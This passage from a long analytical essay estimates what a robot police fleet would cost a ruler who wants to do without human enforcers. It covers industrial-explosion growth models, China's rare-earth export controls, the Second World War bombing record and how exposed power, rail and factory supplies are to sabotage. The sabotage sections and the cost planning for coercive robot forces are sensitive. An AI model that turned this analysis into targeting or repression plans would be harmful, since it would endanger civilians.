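| Robots destroyed in a year | none | 2.6% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Service life | 8 years | 3.1% | 3 years | 4.0% |

Computing has the largest effect on the total cost because estimates of how much each robot needs vary ten-thousandfold. But using less computing than the central estimate would save little, since servers and their electricity make up only about an eighth of the total.

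Remote operators, whose pay isn't included in the price of any machine, would add about $1 trillion a year at Waymo's ratio of people to vehicles and the same $30 an hour. Service life affects the total least, even though it determines how many robots the factories have to build.

The effects of some of these assumptions multiply. If robots cost $300,000 each and also work at a tenth of an officer's speed, the fleet takes 76% of world GDP, although neither assumption alone raises the share above 23%.

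A shortage of a single part could make even an affordable fleet impossible to build. The middle fleet's yearly replacements, for example, would need about 330 million planetary and cycloidal reducers, 66 times as many as the world makes in a year.

If we also assume that a reducer costs $500, the whole order comes to about $170 billion, or 0.14% of world GDP. But much of GDP is rent, haircuts, school lessons and other services that can't be turned into gears. Government spending would first raise the price of existing reducers and divert them from other industries. The fleet would get enough only after suppliers built new production lines. An estimate therefore needs both checks, because the share of GDP measures only whether a government could pay.

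### How fast machines can make more machines

The analysis so far assumes that the economy stays the same size. Economists who study what happens when machines do all the work often start from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity or ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

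The same tables can show the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate. Suppose there are only two industries, machines and electricity, and the machines include robots that do all the work.

| To make $1 a year of | Electricity used up | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.20 | $1 |
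| Electricity | none | $3 |

An economy that makes $100 of machines a year uses $20 of electricity. It needs $100 of machines in its factories and $60 in its power stations, or $160 in total. If a tenth of these machines wear out each year, $16 of the new machines replace old ones, leaving $84 for expansion.

**growth rate = (machines made − machines worn out) ÷ machines in use**

That is 84 ÷ 160, or 52.5% a year. If new machines start work immediately, output doubles every 16 months.

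Growth is this fast only if the machines are split between industries in the right proportions. If the same $160 were split evenly between factories and power stations, the factories could make only $80 of machines a year, and 40% of the power stations' capacity would be idle. Growth would start at 40%. A real economy has this problem in hundreds of industries, because it has many shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools.

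More expensive energy also slows growth. If power stations needed $6 of machines per dollar of electricity instead of $3, the economy would need $220 of machines to make $100 a year. Growth would fall to 35% a year, and output would take almost two years to double.

### Binder's estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used tables for 398 industries and replaced every worker with robots and computing, at about the same prices as in the fleet's cost estimate. He assumed no other technical progress.

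| Assumptions, each row after the second adding to the one above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories keep their current hours | 1.2 years |
| Factories run day and night, with maintenance breaks | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become dearer, and construction takes time | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because, as Binder explains, people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would also help little without workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

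The result depends on the price of that labour more than Binder's essay suggests. The essay claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not affect growth significantly, but in the series, making bodies ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when factories keep their current hours. That is still extremely fast, but the difference is significant, especially since nobody knows how much computing a capable robot will need.

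Growth would also be slow at first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then about two more to double again. Annual robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

If robot output reached 33 million a year, the middle fleet could take all of it to replace worn-out machines, leaving none for the factories meant to drive growth. While robots are scarce, the fleet's full cost therefore includes the civilian work its robots could have done instead. At a third of human speed and $30 an hour, 166 million robots could do about $8.7 trillion of that work a year, more than twice the fleet's bill for a bad year. This added cost should fall as robots become plentiful and their labour gets cheaper.

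Once the economy has adapted, the fleet's suppliers will have grown much more than the economy as a whole. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1.1% of US output today to 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. An economy twice today's size with that mix would make about 30 times as much machinery as the US does now. The middle fleet needs a 66-fold increase in reducers, more than twice that, although reducer output could grow faster than machinery output in general. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change so much.

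### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a similar change in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, mainly by bringing ordinary workers and firms closer to the best ones and by moving office workers into manual jobs.

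In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. In the third, very small machines build things at a molecular scale, and doubling takes days or weeks. The estimate of days or weeks comes from an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

In the first stage, the middle fleet would cost only about 0.35% of GDP, but this would not help a ruler who wants to do without people, because human workers would still build everything and the robots might not yet be good enough to replace police. A ruler would get both the growth and the independence from workers only in the second stage.

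Davidson and Hadshar reach their one-year doubling time in two ways. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this because automated factories could run all night and AI could manage them better. The other method compares the value of a robot's work with the cost of building it, which gives five months. They raise that to one or two years to account for the need to build new factories quickly, then lower it to about one year because design and management would be cheaper.

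Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both estimates also assume AI that can operate robots about as well as people control their own bodies. Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

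### What growth does to the fleet's share

Let F be the number of times larger the fleet has become and n the number of times the economy has doubled. If the cost of a robot stays the same:

**new share = 3.5% × F ÷ 2ⁿ**

The table applies this formula to a fleet that stays at 166 million, one that doubles once for every two doublings of the economy, and one that grows as fast as the economy. The fifth column uses Binder's electricity estimates for the first two doublings, then assumes each further doubling takes one year. The last column assumes growth of 5% a year.

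| Doublings of the economy | Fixed fleet | Fleet doubles half as often | Fleet keeps pace | Years, rapid growth | Years, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 7 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 9 | 71 |

These figures are closer to shares of physical output than of GDP. Binder does not convert his results into GDP because goods would become so cheap that today's prices would mean little.

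A fixed fleet is a reasonable assumption if the government only has to police its own population, because the size of the force it needs depends on how many people there are, rather than how much they produce. After output has doubled five times, even the largest fleet would take only about 0.2% of it, which a government could easily afford.

Rivalry between governments could keep the share from falling. If two governments each want a fleet at least as large as the other's, neither can safely stop adding robots while the other's economy grows. At a constant 3.5% of output, the middle fleet would reach 5.3 billion robots after five doublings of output, or almost two for every three people. A fleet that large would have little to do with policing, but a ruler who depended on it might still want it.

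Opponents inside the country could also raise the cost, since they might get cheap drones from the same factories. After three doublings, they would have to destroy the equivalent of the whole middle fleet about six times a year to keep its share of the economy at 3.5%. Ukraine loses cargo robots at roughly that rate when they go out once a week, so keeping the share that high would take something like a permanent war. Smaller increases in attacks would slow the share's fall but not stop it.

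Building the fleet also slows the economic growth needed to support it. In the two-industry example, if the government takes a tenth of all new machines for enforcement, growth falls from 52.5% to 46% a year. The economy then takes only two months longer to double, but after ten years a rival that had reinvested everything would have an economy almost twice as large.

A ruler has to choose between a larger fleet now and more factories to build one later. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A government that felt safe at home would probably do better to build the factories first, though it would also need to protect them from sabotage.

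### Objections to rapid growth

Chips are one possible bottleneck, because advanced ones need long supply chains and highly specialised factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy, so even much higher spending on chips would be a small part of the total. But this has the same weakness as comparing reducers with GDP, because a shortage of an input can limit production even when it is a small share of spending. Even tables with 398 industries are too coarse to separate the most advanced chips from ordinary ones. The concern about chips seems strong for the first few years and weaker after that, when manufacturers have had time to build more plants.

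Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Making machines better at tasks they already do helps less and less, because the tasks people still do limit total output. This suggests that automating almost every task could raise output much less than automating all of them.

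Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the work that still needs people. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By then, a middle fleet that stayed the same size would take less than 0.2% of output.

The reply works only if most of those people can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. Someone who used to drive a lorry may not be able to repair chip-making equipment. And if all production depended on the remaining one task in 20, the people doing it could stop the economy by striking. That would be a serious problem for a ruler who wants robots because people can disobey, even if growth continued.

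Construction delays have a smaller effect. Machines produce nothing until their factory is finished, and this delay matters more when the economy is growing quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that even an average wait of two years for new structures would raise the doubling time from about 11 to 17 months. Because builders add materials gradually, that average wait corresponds to projects that take about four years, which is longer than most factories take to build.

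Running out of oil is a bigger problem. Binder calculates that building the factories and equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With factories running day and night, solar panels with four hours of battery storage would give a doubling time of about 1.5 years, and nuclear power about 1.4. These figures leave out construction delays, and Binder puts the doubling time for an electrified economy closer to two years than one. Doubling on solar power could take longer still, because four hours of storage won't keep a factory running all night.

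Metals are less of a constraint. Lower-grade ores make copper and nickel dearer to mine, but mining is only about 1% of output.

None of these replies shows that an industrial explosion is likely. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder's analyses show that one is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work. Binder similarly writes in his series that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen.

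Economists' models also support a conditional claim better than a prediction. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if machines did no research. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review that defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, warns against high confidence because economists are using the models far outside the conditions they have been tested in.

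Governments might also restrict the robots. Binder doubts this could last, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than the others. He may underestimate how long a few powerful governments could cooperate, especially if each feared a rival's robot army more than it wanted the extra output.

Sytsma (2025), an economist at RAND, estimated much slower growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 with AI agents that can replace workers and researchers and can copy themselves. Average growth was 4–6% a year, although in some runs the economy became several orders of magnitude larger than it would with AI that only assists people. The results depended most on how much computing an AI worker needs and how much the economy invests in computing.

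At 5% growth, the economy takes 14 years to double, and in that time the government would have to replace the middle fleet almost three times. A fleet planned for the next decade would therefore need a budget close to 3.5% of GDP, unless robots are already building most of the factories.

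## Sabotage of factories, power and supply lines

A government that can pay for a robot fleet can still lose the use of it if supplies of electricity, magnets or spare parts stop. Opponents who cannot destroy robots as fast as factories replace them may instead attack the factories, or the power stations and railways that supply them. A foreign supplier can do similar damage by refusing to sell.

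Users of a supply notice nothing until their stocks run out:

**length of shortage = time to restore or replace the supply − time that stocks last**

A supply is most exposed to sabotage when a few places make most of it, damage takes long to repair, users hold small stocks and no substitute exists. The fleet itself counts as a stock, because every robot in service already contains its magnets, gears and chips. Based on the test fleets' figures, it could keep running without new supplies for anywhere from moments to years.

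| What stops arriving | What the fleet falls back on | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the servers | Whatever the robots can do on their own | Moments, for any task that needs the servers |
| Electricity at the depots | The robots' batteries | About four hours |
| Spare parts | Depot stocks | Days or weeks |
| New batteries | Batteries in use | A third pass their rated life within six months, but still work |
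| New robots | Robots in use | A fifth wear out within a year |

A three-month halt in robot production would shrink a finished fleet by about 5% in calm times and 10% during heavy unrest. The same halt would matter more while the fleet is growing, because the government would have to keep its human police for longer. A ruler would therefore depend on suppliers most during construction.

### Who makes what the fleet needs

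| Supply | Where it comes from | Time to replace a lost producer | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China, 94% | Years | Weaker magnets in bigger motors |
| Battery cells | China, over three quarters | A year or more | Other battery types, often from the same makers |
| Advanced processors | Mostly Taiwan | Years | Older chips that use more electricity |
| Precision reducers | Mostly Japan and China | A year or more | Designs with fewer precise joints |
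| Electricity | Many power stations, usually nearby | Hours to years | Generators, solar panels |
| Software and communications | Often one supplier for a whole fleet | Minutes to months | Abilities on board |

Magnets are the clearest case of supply concentrated in one country. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from each other. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Its share of magnet production was about 50% in 2005.

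Other countries are catching up in refining. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026) projects that the top refiner's share will fall from 85% in 2025 to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. But the magnet factories planned outside the dominant supplier could use only a third of the rare earths that mines there are projected to produce by 2035.

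The IEA estimates that closing the gap would take about $60 billion over ten years. That is 2% of what the middle test fleet costs in one calm year, so money is a smaller obstacle than equipment and skill. Few companies outside China make the machinery for refining and magnet production, and buyers can wait several years for it.

A robot designer can use weaker magnets instead, but the robot would have bulkier joints and would probably need more energy to carry them around. Elon Musk said in 2025 that Tesla's cars could mostly do without the stronger magnets, but that the arm motors in its Optimus humanoid robot could not, because they have to fit into a small space without overheating or breaking, Fortune reported.

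China also makes most of the finished robots. Its companies had close to 90% of the humanoid market in 2025, and all American makers together sold fewer than 500 robots, according to Vision of Humanity, which summarises an article by a former Google Cloud and Airbus employee. A government that bought finished robots would depend on China for both the robots and their spare parts.

Several stages of battery production take place in China. Electric Energy Online (2026) reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA follows most closely, with an average share of about 70%. But a government could ease a battery shortage by keeping robots on old batteries and accepting shorter shifts, because a battery past its rated life can still hold most of its original charge.

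Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors used for AI, and a rival would need years to build equivalent plants. Other chips depend on a single material, such as gallium, which is used in the power electronics and radio equipment that a robot needs for charging and communication. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). But servers last about five years, so a chip shortage would only gradually affect a fleet that already had all its computers.

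A shortage of reducer gears would slow the production of humanoids but affect a finished fleet less, because working gears last for years. A loss of electricity would affect the fleet much sooner, because almost nobody can store more than a few hours' worth. No single country can withhold electricity from everyone, but large transformers can take two years or more to replace.

A single software fault can disable a whole fleet at once. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper on robots controlled by advanced AI, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could exploit a flaw common to millions of machines. They are concerned about hijacked civilian robots attacking people, but a police force that runs on one program has the same weakness. A ruler could run several independently written programs across the fleet and still standardise the hardware to save on spares. If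 four programs each ran a quarter of the robots, a bad update to one would disable only that quarter, but the government would have to develop and test all four.

Jamming can also disrupt communications. Russia announced in August 2026 that it had begun mass production of a system to jam Starlink, according to a headline in Militarnyi. Jamming takes effect immediately but lasts only while the jammer is running, whereas a company can withhold its service indefinitely.

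### China's export controls

China sharply reduced other countries' supply of magnets in 2025 without damaging any factories. In April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Magnet exports halved that month. In May they fell to 1,238 tonnes, 74% less than a year earlier, according to customs data reported by GDN Online.

The United States lost even more. It received 46 tonnes of magnets in May, and figures from Adamas Intelligence (2025), a research firm, imply a fall of 92% since March. Chinese customs officers also held up some magnets that needed no licence, on suspicion that they contained restricted elements. Adamas described American buyers as living "hand-to-mouth", so they had little stock to fall back on.

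China's export controls covered only some rare earth products, so its total rare earth exports still rose by 23% in May to their highest level in a year, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). Yet by early June, several European car-parts plants had stopped work. Anyone who monitors a fleet's supplies needs figures for each part, since a national total can rise while a particular part runs out.

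Musk said that China's export controls on magnets had disrupted production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not serve military purposes (The Standard's *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*). He replied that they were "just going into a humanoid robot", but a government that was openly replacing its soldiers with humanoids could not give that assurance.

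China eventually granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months. In October 2025 it announced broader controls, which added five more elements and would have required licences for parts made anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

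China suspended the October rules in November. In return, the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium and some other materials to the United States, until 27 January. But the ordinary licensing rules and a ban on exports for American military use remain, according to an analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

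China's first round of controls shows how quickly a dominant supplier can create a shortage, but it is weaker evidence of how long one would last, because China chose to end it. A finished fleet could have waited for the shortage to end, but a fleet under construction might have lost several months of growth, and its owner would have had to bargain with China.

Stockpiling would reduce that dependence. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for all countries outside China at about $200 million, which is tiny compared with the losses it could prevent. However, that estimate covers current demand, which a robot fleet would greatly increase. Assuming each humanoid contains 2 kg of magnets and magnets cost $100 per kilogram, a year of replacements for the middle fleet would need 66,000 tonnes, worth $6.6 billion, or less than 1% of the price of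 the robots. But the customs figures imply that China normally exports only about 57,000 tonnes a year to all customers, so a government elsewhere would have to build up its stock over many years.

Another response is to use less of the rare earths. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to save and replace them, and its demand fell to 30% below the 2010 level. A ruler who achieved the same cut would still need 46,000 tonnes a year for the middle fleet.

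How much this matters depends on who rules. A Chinese government would control the magnet supply. A world government would have no foreign supplier to fear, but would need to keep order in the region that makes nearly all the magnets. An American or European government would need a stockpile or China's consent.

### What bombing did to German industry

The most detailed record of attacks on industry comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. At the end of the Second World War, its staff examined German production records and questioned the people who had run the factories. The table lists the survey's findings alongside two recent cases.

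| Target | Lowest level reached | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, 1943 | 35% of output before the raid | Complete by autumn 1944 |
| Synthetic oil plants, 1944 | 5% of output before the raids | Slight |
| German railways, from September 1944 | 24% of August's freight-car loadings | None before the surrender |
| Russian refineries, August 2026 | Petrol output at 70% of domestic demand | Not yet clear |
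| Berlin's electricity, January 2026 | About 98% of households still had power | Just over four days |

Bearings looked like an ideal target because almost every machine with moving parts needs them, and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers badly damaged those plants. Assuming factories elsewhere kept working normally, Germany lost about a third of its bearing output.

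The attackers could not keep up the raids. They lost 36 bombers in that one. When they returned in October, they lost 62 of 228 bombers, and another 138 came back damaged. They did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

Germany used the time to put one official in charge of bearing production, with priority for workers and materials, and to spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks of bearings. Many machine tools had also survived inside ruined buildings. The Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

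The attacks on oil, which began in May 1944, had very different results. Germany had little crude oil and made most of its aviation fuel from coal, in 13 synthetic plants and a few smaller ones. By September, the plants' monthly output of all fuels had fallen from 316,000 tonnes to 17,000, and their output of aviation fuel had fallen from 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000.

Repair was as energetic as it had been for bearings, with up to 350,000 people working on it. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But bombers attacked it 22 times in all, and over the following year it averaged 9% of its capacity. Leuna received about 18,000 tons of bombs, one and a half times as much as the entire campaign against bearings.

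### Why oil fell and bearings recovered

Oil production fell much further than bearing production, even though bearings were the more concentrated industry, with half of all output in one place. Concentration therefore does not explain the difference, and the other three tests explain more.

Germany's fuel stocks were small compared with its use. Consumption exceeded production from May 1944, and reserves were almost gone within six months. A bearing, by contrast, keeps working in its machine for years after the factory that made it has closed. Pilots also had no substitute for their fuel, whereas engineers could find other bearings. Germany could move a workshop's machine tools to another building, but it could not easily split up a synthetic oil plant, which is one vast connected system.

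Part of the difference was that by the summer of 1944, the German air force could no longer stop the bombers from returning. If the bombers had been able to hit Schweinfurt every few weeks in 1943, there might have been a serious shortage of bearings too. The Survey concluded that no essential industry stayed out of action after a single attack, and that "persistent re-attack was necessary".

For a robot fleet, magnets and reducers are more like bearings. They are small and long-lasting, and a government with enough machine tools could spread their production over many workshops. Electricity and computing are more like fuel, because robots use them immediately. A fleet with plenty of gears but no power would resemble the German air force in 1944, when German factories delivered almost 40,000 aircraft, up from 15,600 in 1942, but the air force had too little fuel and too few trained pilots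 to use them.

Attacks on some German plants also disrupted others that depended on them. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it got its hydrogen from Leuna. The oil plants also made much of the country's nitrogen, which is needed for explosives and fertiliser, and monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tonnes to 20,000. Two robot suppliers that look independent may likewise buy from the same chemical plant or machine-tool maker.

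Attacks on less important targets could even help Germany's war effort. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), a former member of the Survey recalls that the major raids on Hamburg put bank, restaurant and shop workers out of work, which made them available to the shipyards.

### Railways

The Strategic Bombing Survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the German economy. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Power stations and factories ran on coal carried by rail and canal, so the decline affected nearly everything. Spreading factories out had protected them from bombs, but parts then had to travel further.

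By then the attackers had complete control of the air and dropped an enormous tonnage of bombs. French resistance groups had neither advantage and achieved less. Recorded acts of sabotage in France, on railways and elsewhere, rose from an average of 60 a month in 1942 to 1,080 in early 1944, according to the French history site Chemins de mémoire.

Railway workers contributed most around the Normandy landings, when they delayed German troops on their way to the front, which the historian Ribeill calls essential. He finds that they did much less to stop the trains carrying French goods to Germany. Between 1940 and 1944, 45 million tonnes of ore and fuel crossed the border points of the railway's eastern region, according to the railway history association AHICF.

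Track is quick to repair, which may explain part of this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Allied bombing plan mostly ignored open line for that reason and concentrated on a few important railway centres. The railways were also already in poor condition because Germany had taken a third of the locomotives and wagons. The effects of sabotage, bombing and neglect are therefore hard to separate. The wartime *Plan of Sabotage*, which reports an Allied announcement that the resistance had paralysed road and rail traffic, is propaganda as well as evidence.

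A delay of a few days can decide a battle. Similarly, opponents of a robot police force could gain far more from delaying reinforcements during an uprising than from stopping one delivery of parts in a quiet month. A yearly average of lost deliveries would hide that risk.

### Refineries and power in the 2020s

Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries resembles the attack on German oil, but with drones instead of bombers. By late August 2026, Russia was making about 80,000 tonnes of petrol a day against domestic demand of about 115,000, according to Reuters figures in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Russia had started importing petrol, and several regions had limited sales.

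Refineries are large, fixed and hard to repair, and Ukraine can attack them repeatedly. President Zelensky said his country was averaging 300 long-range drones a day and wanted 1,000. Even 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, far more than an underground movement could build today.

Ukraine has also struck Russian drone factories, but neither side has published reliable figures for lost output. The strikes have clearly not stopped the industry. In August 2026, Zelensky called for more interceptors because Russia was using its newer jet-powered attack drones more often. Drone assembly can move into almost any large building, which makes it more like bearing production than oil production.

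Serious arson attacks hit Berlin's electricity supply in September 2025 and January 2026. The January attack cut power to about 45,000 households, roughly 2% of those in the city, some for more than four days in freezing weather. A police fleet spread across Berlin would have kept power at nearly all its charging points.

A simple formula gives the average effect of repeated attacks:

**average share of supply lost = attacks a year × share lost per attack × length of each outage in years**

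If each attack cut power to 2% of Berlin for four days, it would take about 450 attacks a year to keep an average of a tenth of the city without power. Halving the repair time would lower that average as much as preventing half of the attacks. Repair crews and spare equipment may therefore be a better investment than guards, especially where the network is long.

No modern case shows what a sustained campaign would do to a whole grid. Allied planners mostly spared German power stations because they believed the grid could send electricity wherever it was needed. The Strategic Bombing Survey later concluded that they had been wrong. German officials had worried throughout the war that the Allies would discover how little spare capacity the grid had. But the survey's conclusion is about attacks that never took place, and it assumes the bombing power of 1944.

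### The cost of guarding a network

The test fleets include only robots that police people. Guarding mines, factories, and power and supply lines takes additional machines, which also need power, parts and repairs.

Railways are a useful example. Germany has about 33,000 km of railway line and 84 million people. At 3 robots per 1,000 people, its part of the smallest test fleet would be about 250,000 robots. For a network of any length:

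**guard robots = length × robots on duty per km ÷ availability**

The table uses the test fleets' 60% availability.

| Way of guarding 33,000 km | Robots | Compared with Germany's police fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One on duty every 100 metres | 550,000 | 220% |
| One on duty every kilometre | 55,000 | 22% |
| Drones, and four robots on duty at a post every 20 km | 11,000 | 4% |

The last row also needs 16,500 drones. Each drone flies for half an hour and charges for an hour, so three drones at each base, with bases 6 km apart, could keep one in the air at all times. Flying back and forth at 10 metres per second, it would pass a typical point every ten minutes. The robots would need vehicles, and at 60 km per hour they could reach any point within about ten minutes.

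This would catch some saboteurs and deter others, but ten minutes is long enough to do damage and leave. Storms and fog would also ground the drones. Preventing nearly all attacks would take something like the option in the first row, which more than triples the fleet. A government would probably choose the cheaper option and repair the damage it failed to prevent.

In a calm year, at $18,000 per robot, the 11,000 robots would cost about $200 million, and one robot per kilometre would cost $1 billion.

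Electricity networks are harder to guard because they are much longer. Germany's high-voltage transmission grid is about as long as its railways, but its power lines of all sizes add up to nearly 2 million km. Keeping one robot on duty per kilometre would take 3.3 million robots, 13 times the country's police fleet. Robots that guard a power line may also charge from it, so if the line fails, they have about four hours of charge left.

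Compact sites need far fewer guards. The middle fleet's servers need 66 GW, which would fill 660 data centres of 100 megawatts each. Keeping 100 robots on duty at each centre would take 110,000 robots, including those off duty, or less than 0.1% of the fleet. This favours putting the most important equipment in a few well-guarded places. However, an enemy with bombers or long-range drones would then know where to strike again, as happened with the German oil plants.

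Guarding adds to the burden of upkeep. Earlier, m stood for the share of the fleet's working hours that robots spend on repairing other robots. If g is the share that goes to guarding supplies:

**total fleet = enforcement robots ÷ (1 − m − g)**

If m is 0.25, the estimate for slow repair robots, the middle fleet grows from 166 million to 221 million. Adding a g of 0.1 raises it to 255 million. If an uprising pushed both m and g to 0.3, the government would need 415 million robots to do the same amount of police work.

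These additions could double-count guards, because the densities of 20 and 40 per 1,000 come from wars in which part of the force was probably already guarding bridges, railways and power stations. The additions apply most clearly to the smallest fleet, whose density comes from ordinary policing. A larger fleet would need extra guards mainly for sites that human armies never had to protect, such as data centres that control the robot police.

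A railway is the same length however many robots depend on it, so protecting it costs less per robot in a large fleet. The cost per robot is highest for a small government that has to protect long lines through hostile territory.

### Can a hostile population cut off the supply?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states may soon be able to produce weapons even without their people's support. A commenter on the essay replies that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out everyone living there. Insurgents choose where to attack and can deny a ruler most of the resources in an area. On this view, a ruler would still need people to accept the government as legitimate.

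The opposing view is that a ruler who wants minerals and robots needs legitimacy less than one who needs taxes and labour. If machines run the mine, the railway and the factory, no workers can strike or let saboteurs in. Stockpiles, dispersed production and surveillance would then protect the supply against outsiders.

Occupied France is evidence against the strongest form of the first claim. Much of the population was hostile, yet Germany moved millions of tonnes of ore and fuel out of the country every year. It used terror, including executions and deportations, but did not kill most of the inhabitants. The Strategic Bombing Survey also found that German workers had lost faith in victory and wanted the war to end, but most of them kept working. One German in a thousand was arrested for a political offence in 1944.

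Both cases are imperfect comparisons. The regimes depended on workers who needed their wages and food rations, so the threat of losing these helped keep order. People the economy no longer needs would have less to lose, but they might also have fewer means of sabotage because they would no longer run the trains.

The French record supports the point about insiders, since the people who delayed German troops in 1944 included railway staff, who knew the system and had a reason to be there. Automation would remove most such workers. It would also concentrate power in the people who write the software and approve updates, and one of them could do more damage than a whole station's railway workers. Vermeer and colleagues add that trained people may be scarce after an attack if robots have taken over most repair work. A ruler who dismissed every technician would have nobody to take over when the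 repair robots failed.

Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian refineries show that attackers do not always need insiders. But Ukraine has a state, an arms industry and foreign support. A population without these would need either help from another government or its own cheap drone factories. The threat from this kind of attack therefore depends partly on whether the ruler has rivals abroad, and a world government would be much safer from it than a national one.

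The evidence on protective measures is also mixed. Stockpiles protected Germany's users of bearings but gave its air force only about six months of fuel. Dispersing aircraft factories helped them recover but then left them dependent on railways that were collapsing.

Arguments that robot forces are resilient often assume friendly territory. In *Our New Model Robot Armies*, Layton argues that a force of many cheap machines would weaken gradually instead of failing all at once, and that a defender can fill its own territory with sensors. His example is an army facing an invader, but a ruler using robots against the local population would have to place those sensors among people who want to break them and who know the area at least as well as the ruler's forces do.

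The claim that no number of robots would be enough seems too strong. A hostile population could probably interrupt supplies for days or weeks and force the ruler to pay for guards and repairs. In the cases where supply fell most and stayed down, a powerful state had attacked repeatedly. But nobody has yet tested a mine or railway that runs without workers in a region where most people want it to fail, so the estimate should allow for much larger losses than the cases in France and Berlin suggest.

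Another participant in the discussion suggests that the disagreement depends on how willing the ruler is to kill. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to massacre civilians, and a ruler who needs workers loses output by killing them. A fully automated force and economy would remove both restraints. If a mine were hard to guard among hostile people, the ruler could then see that as a reason to expel or kill them.
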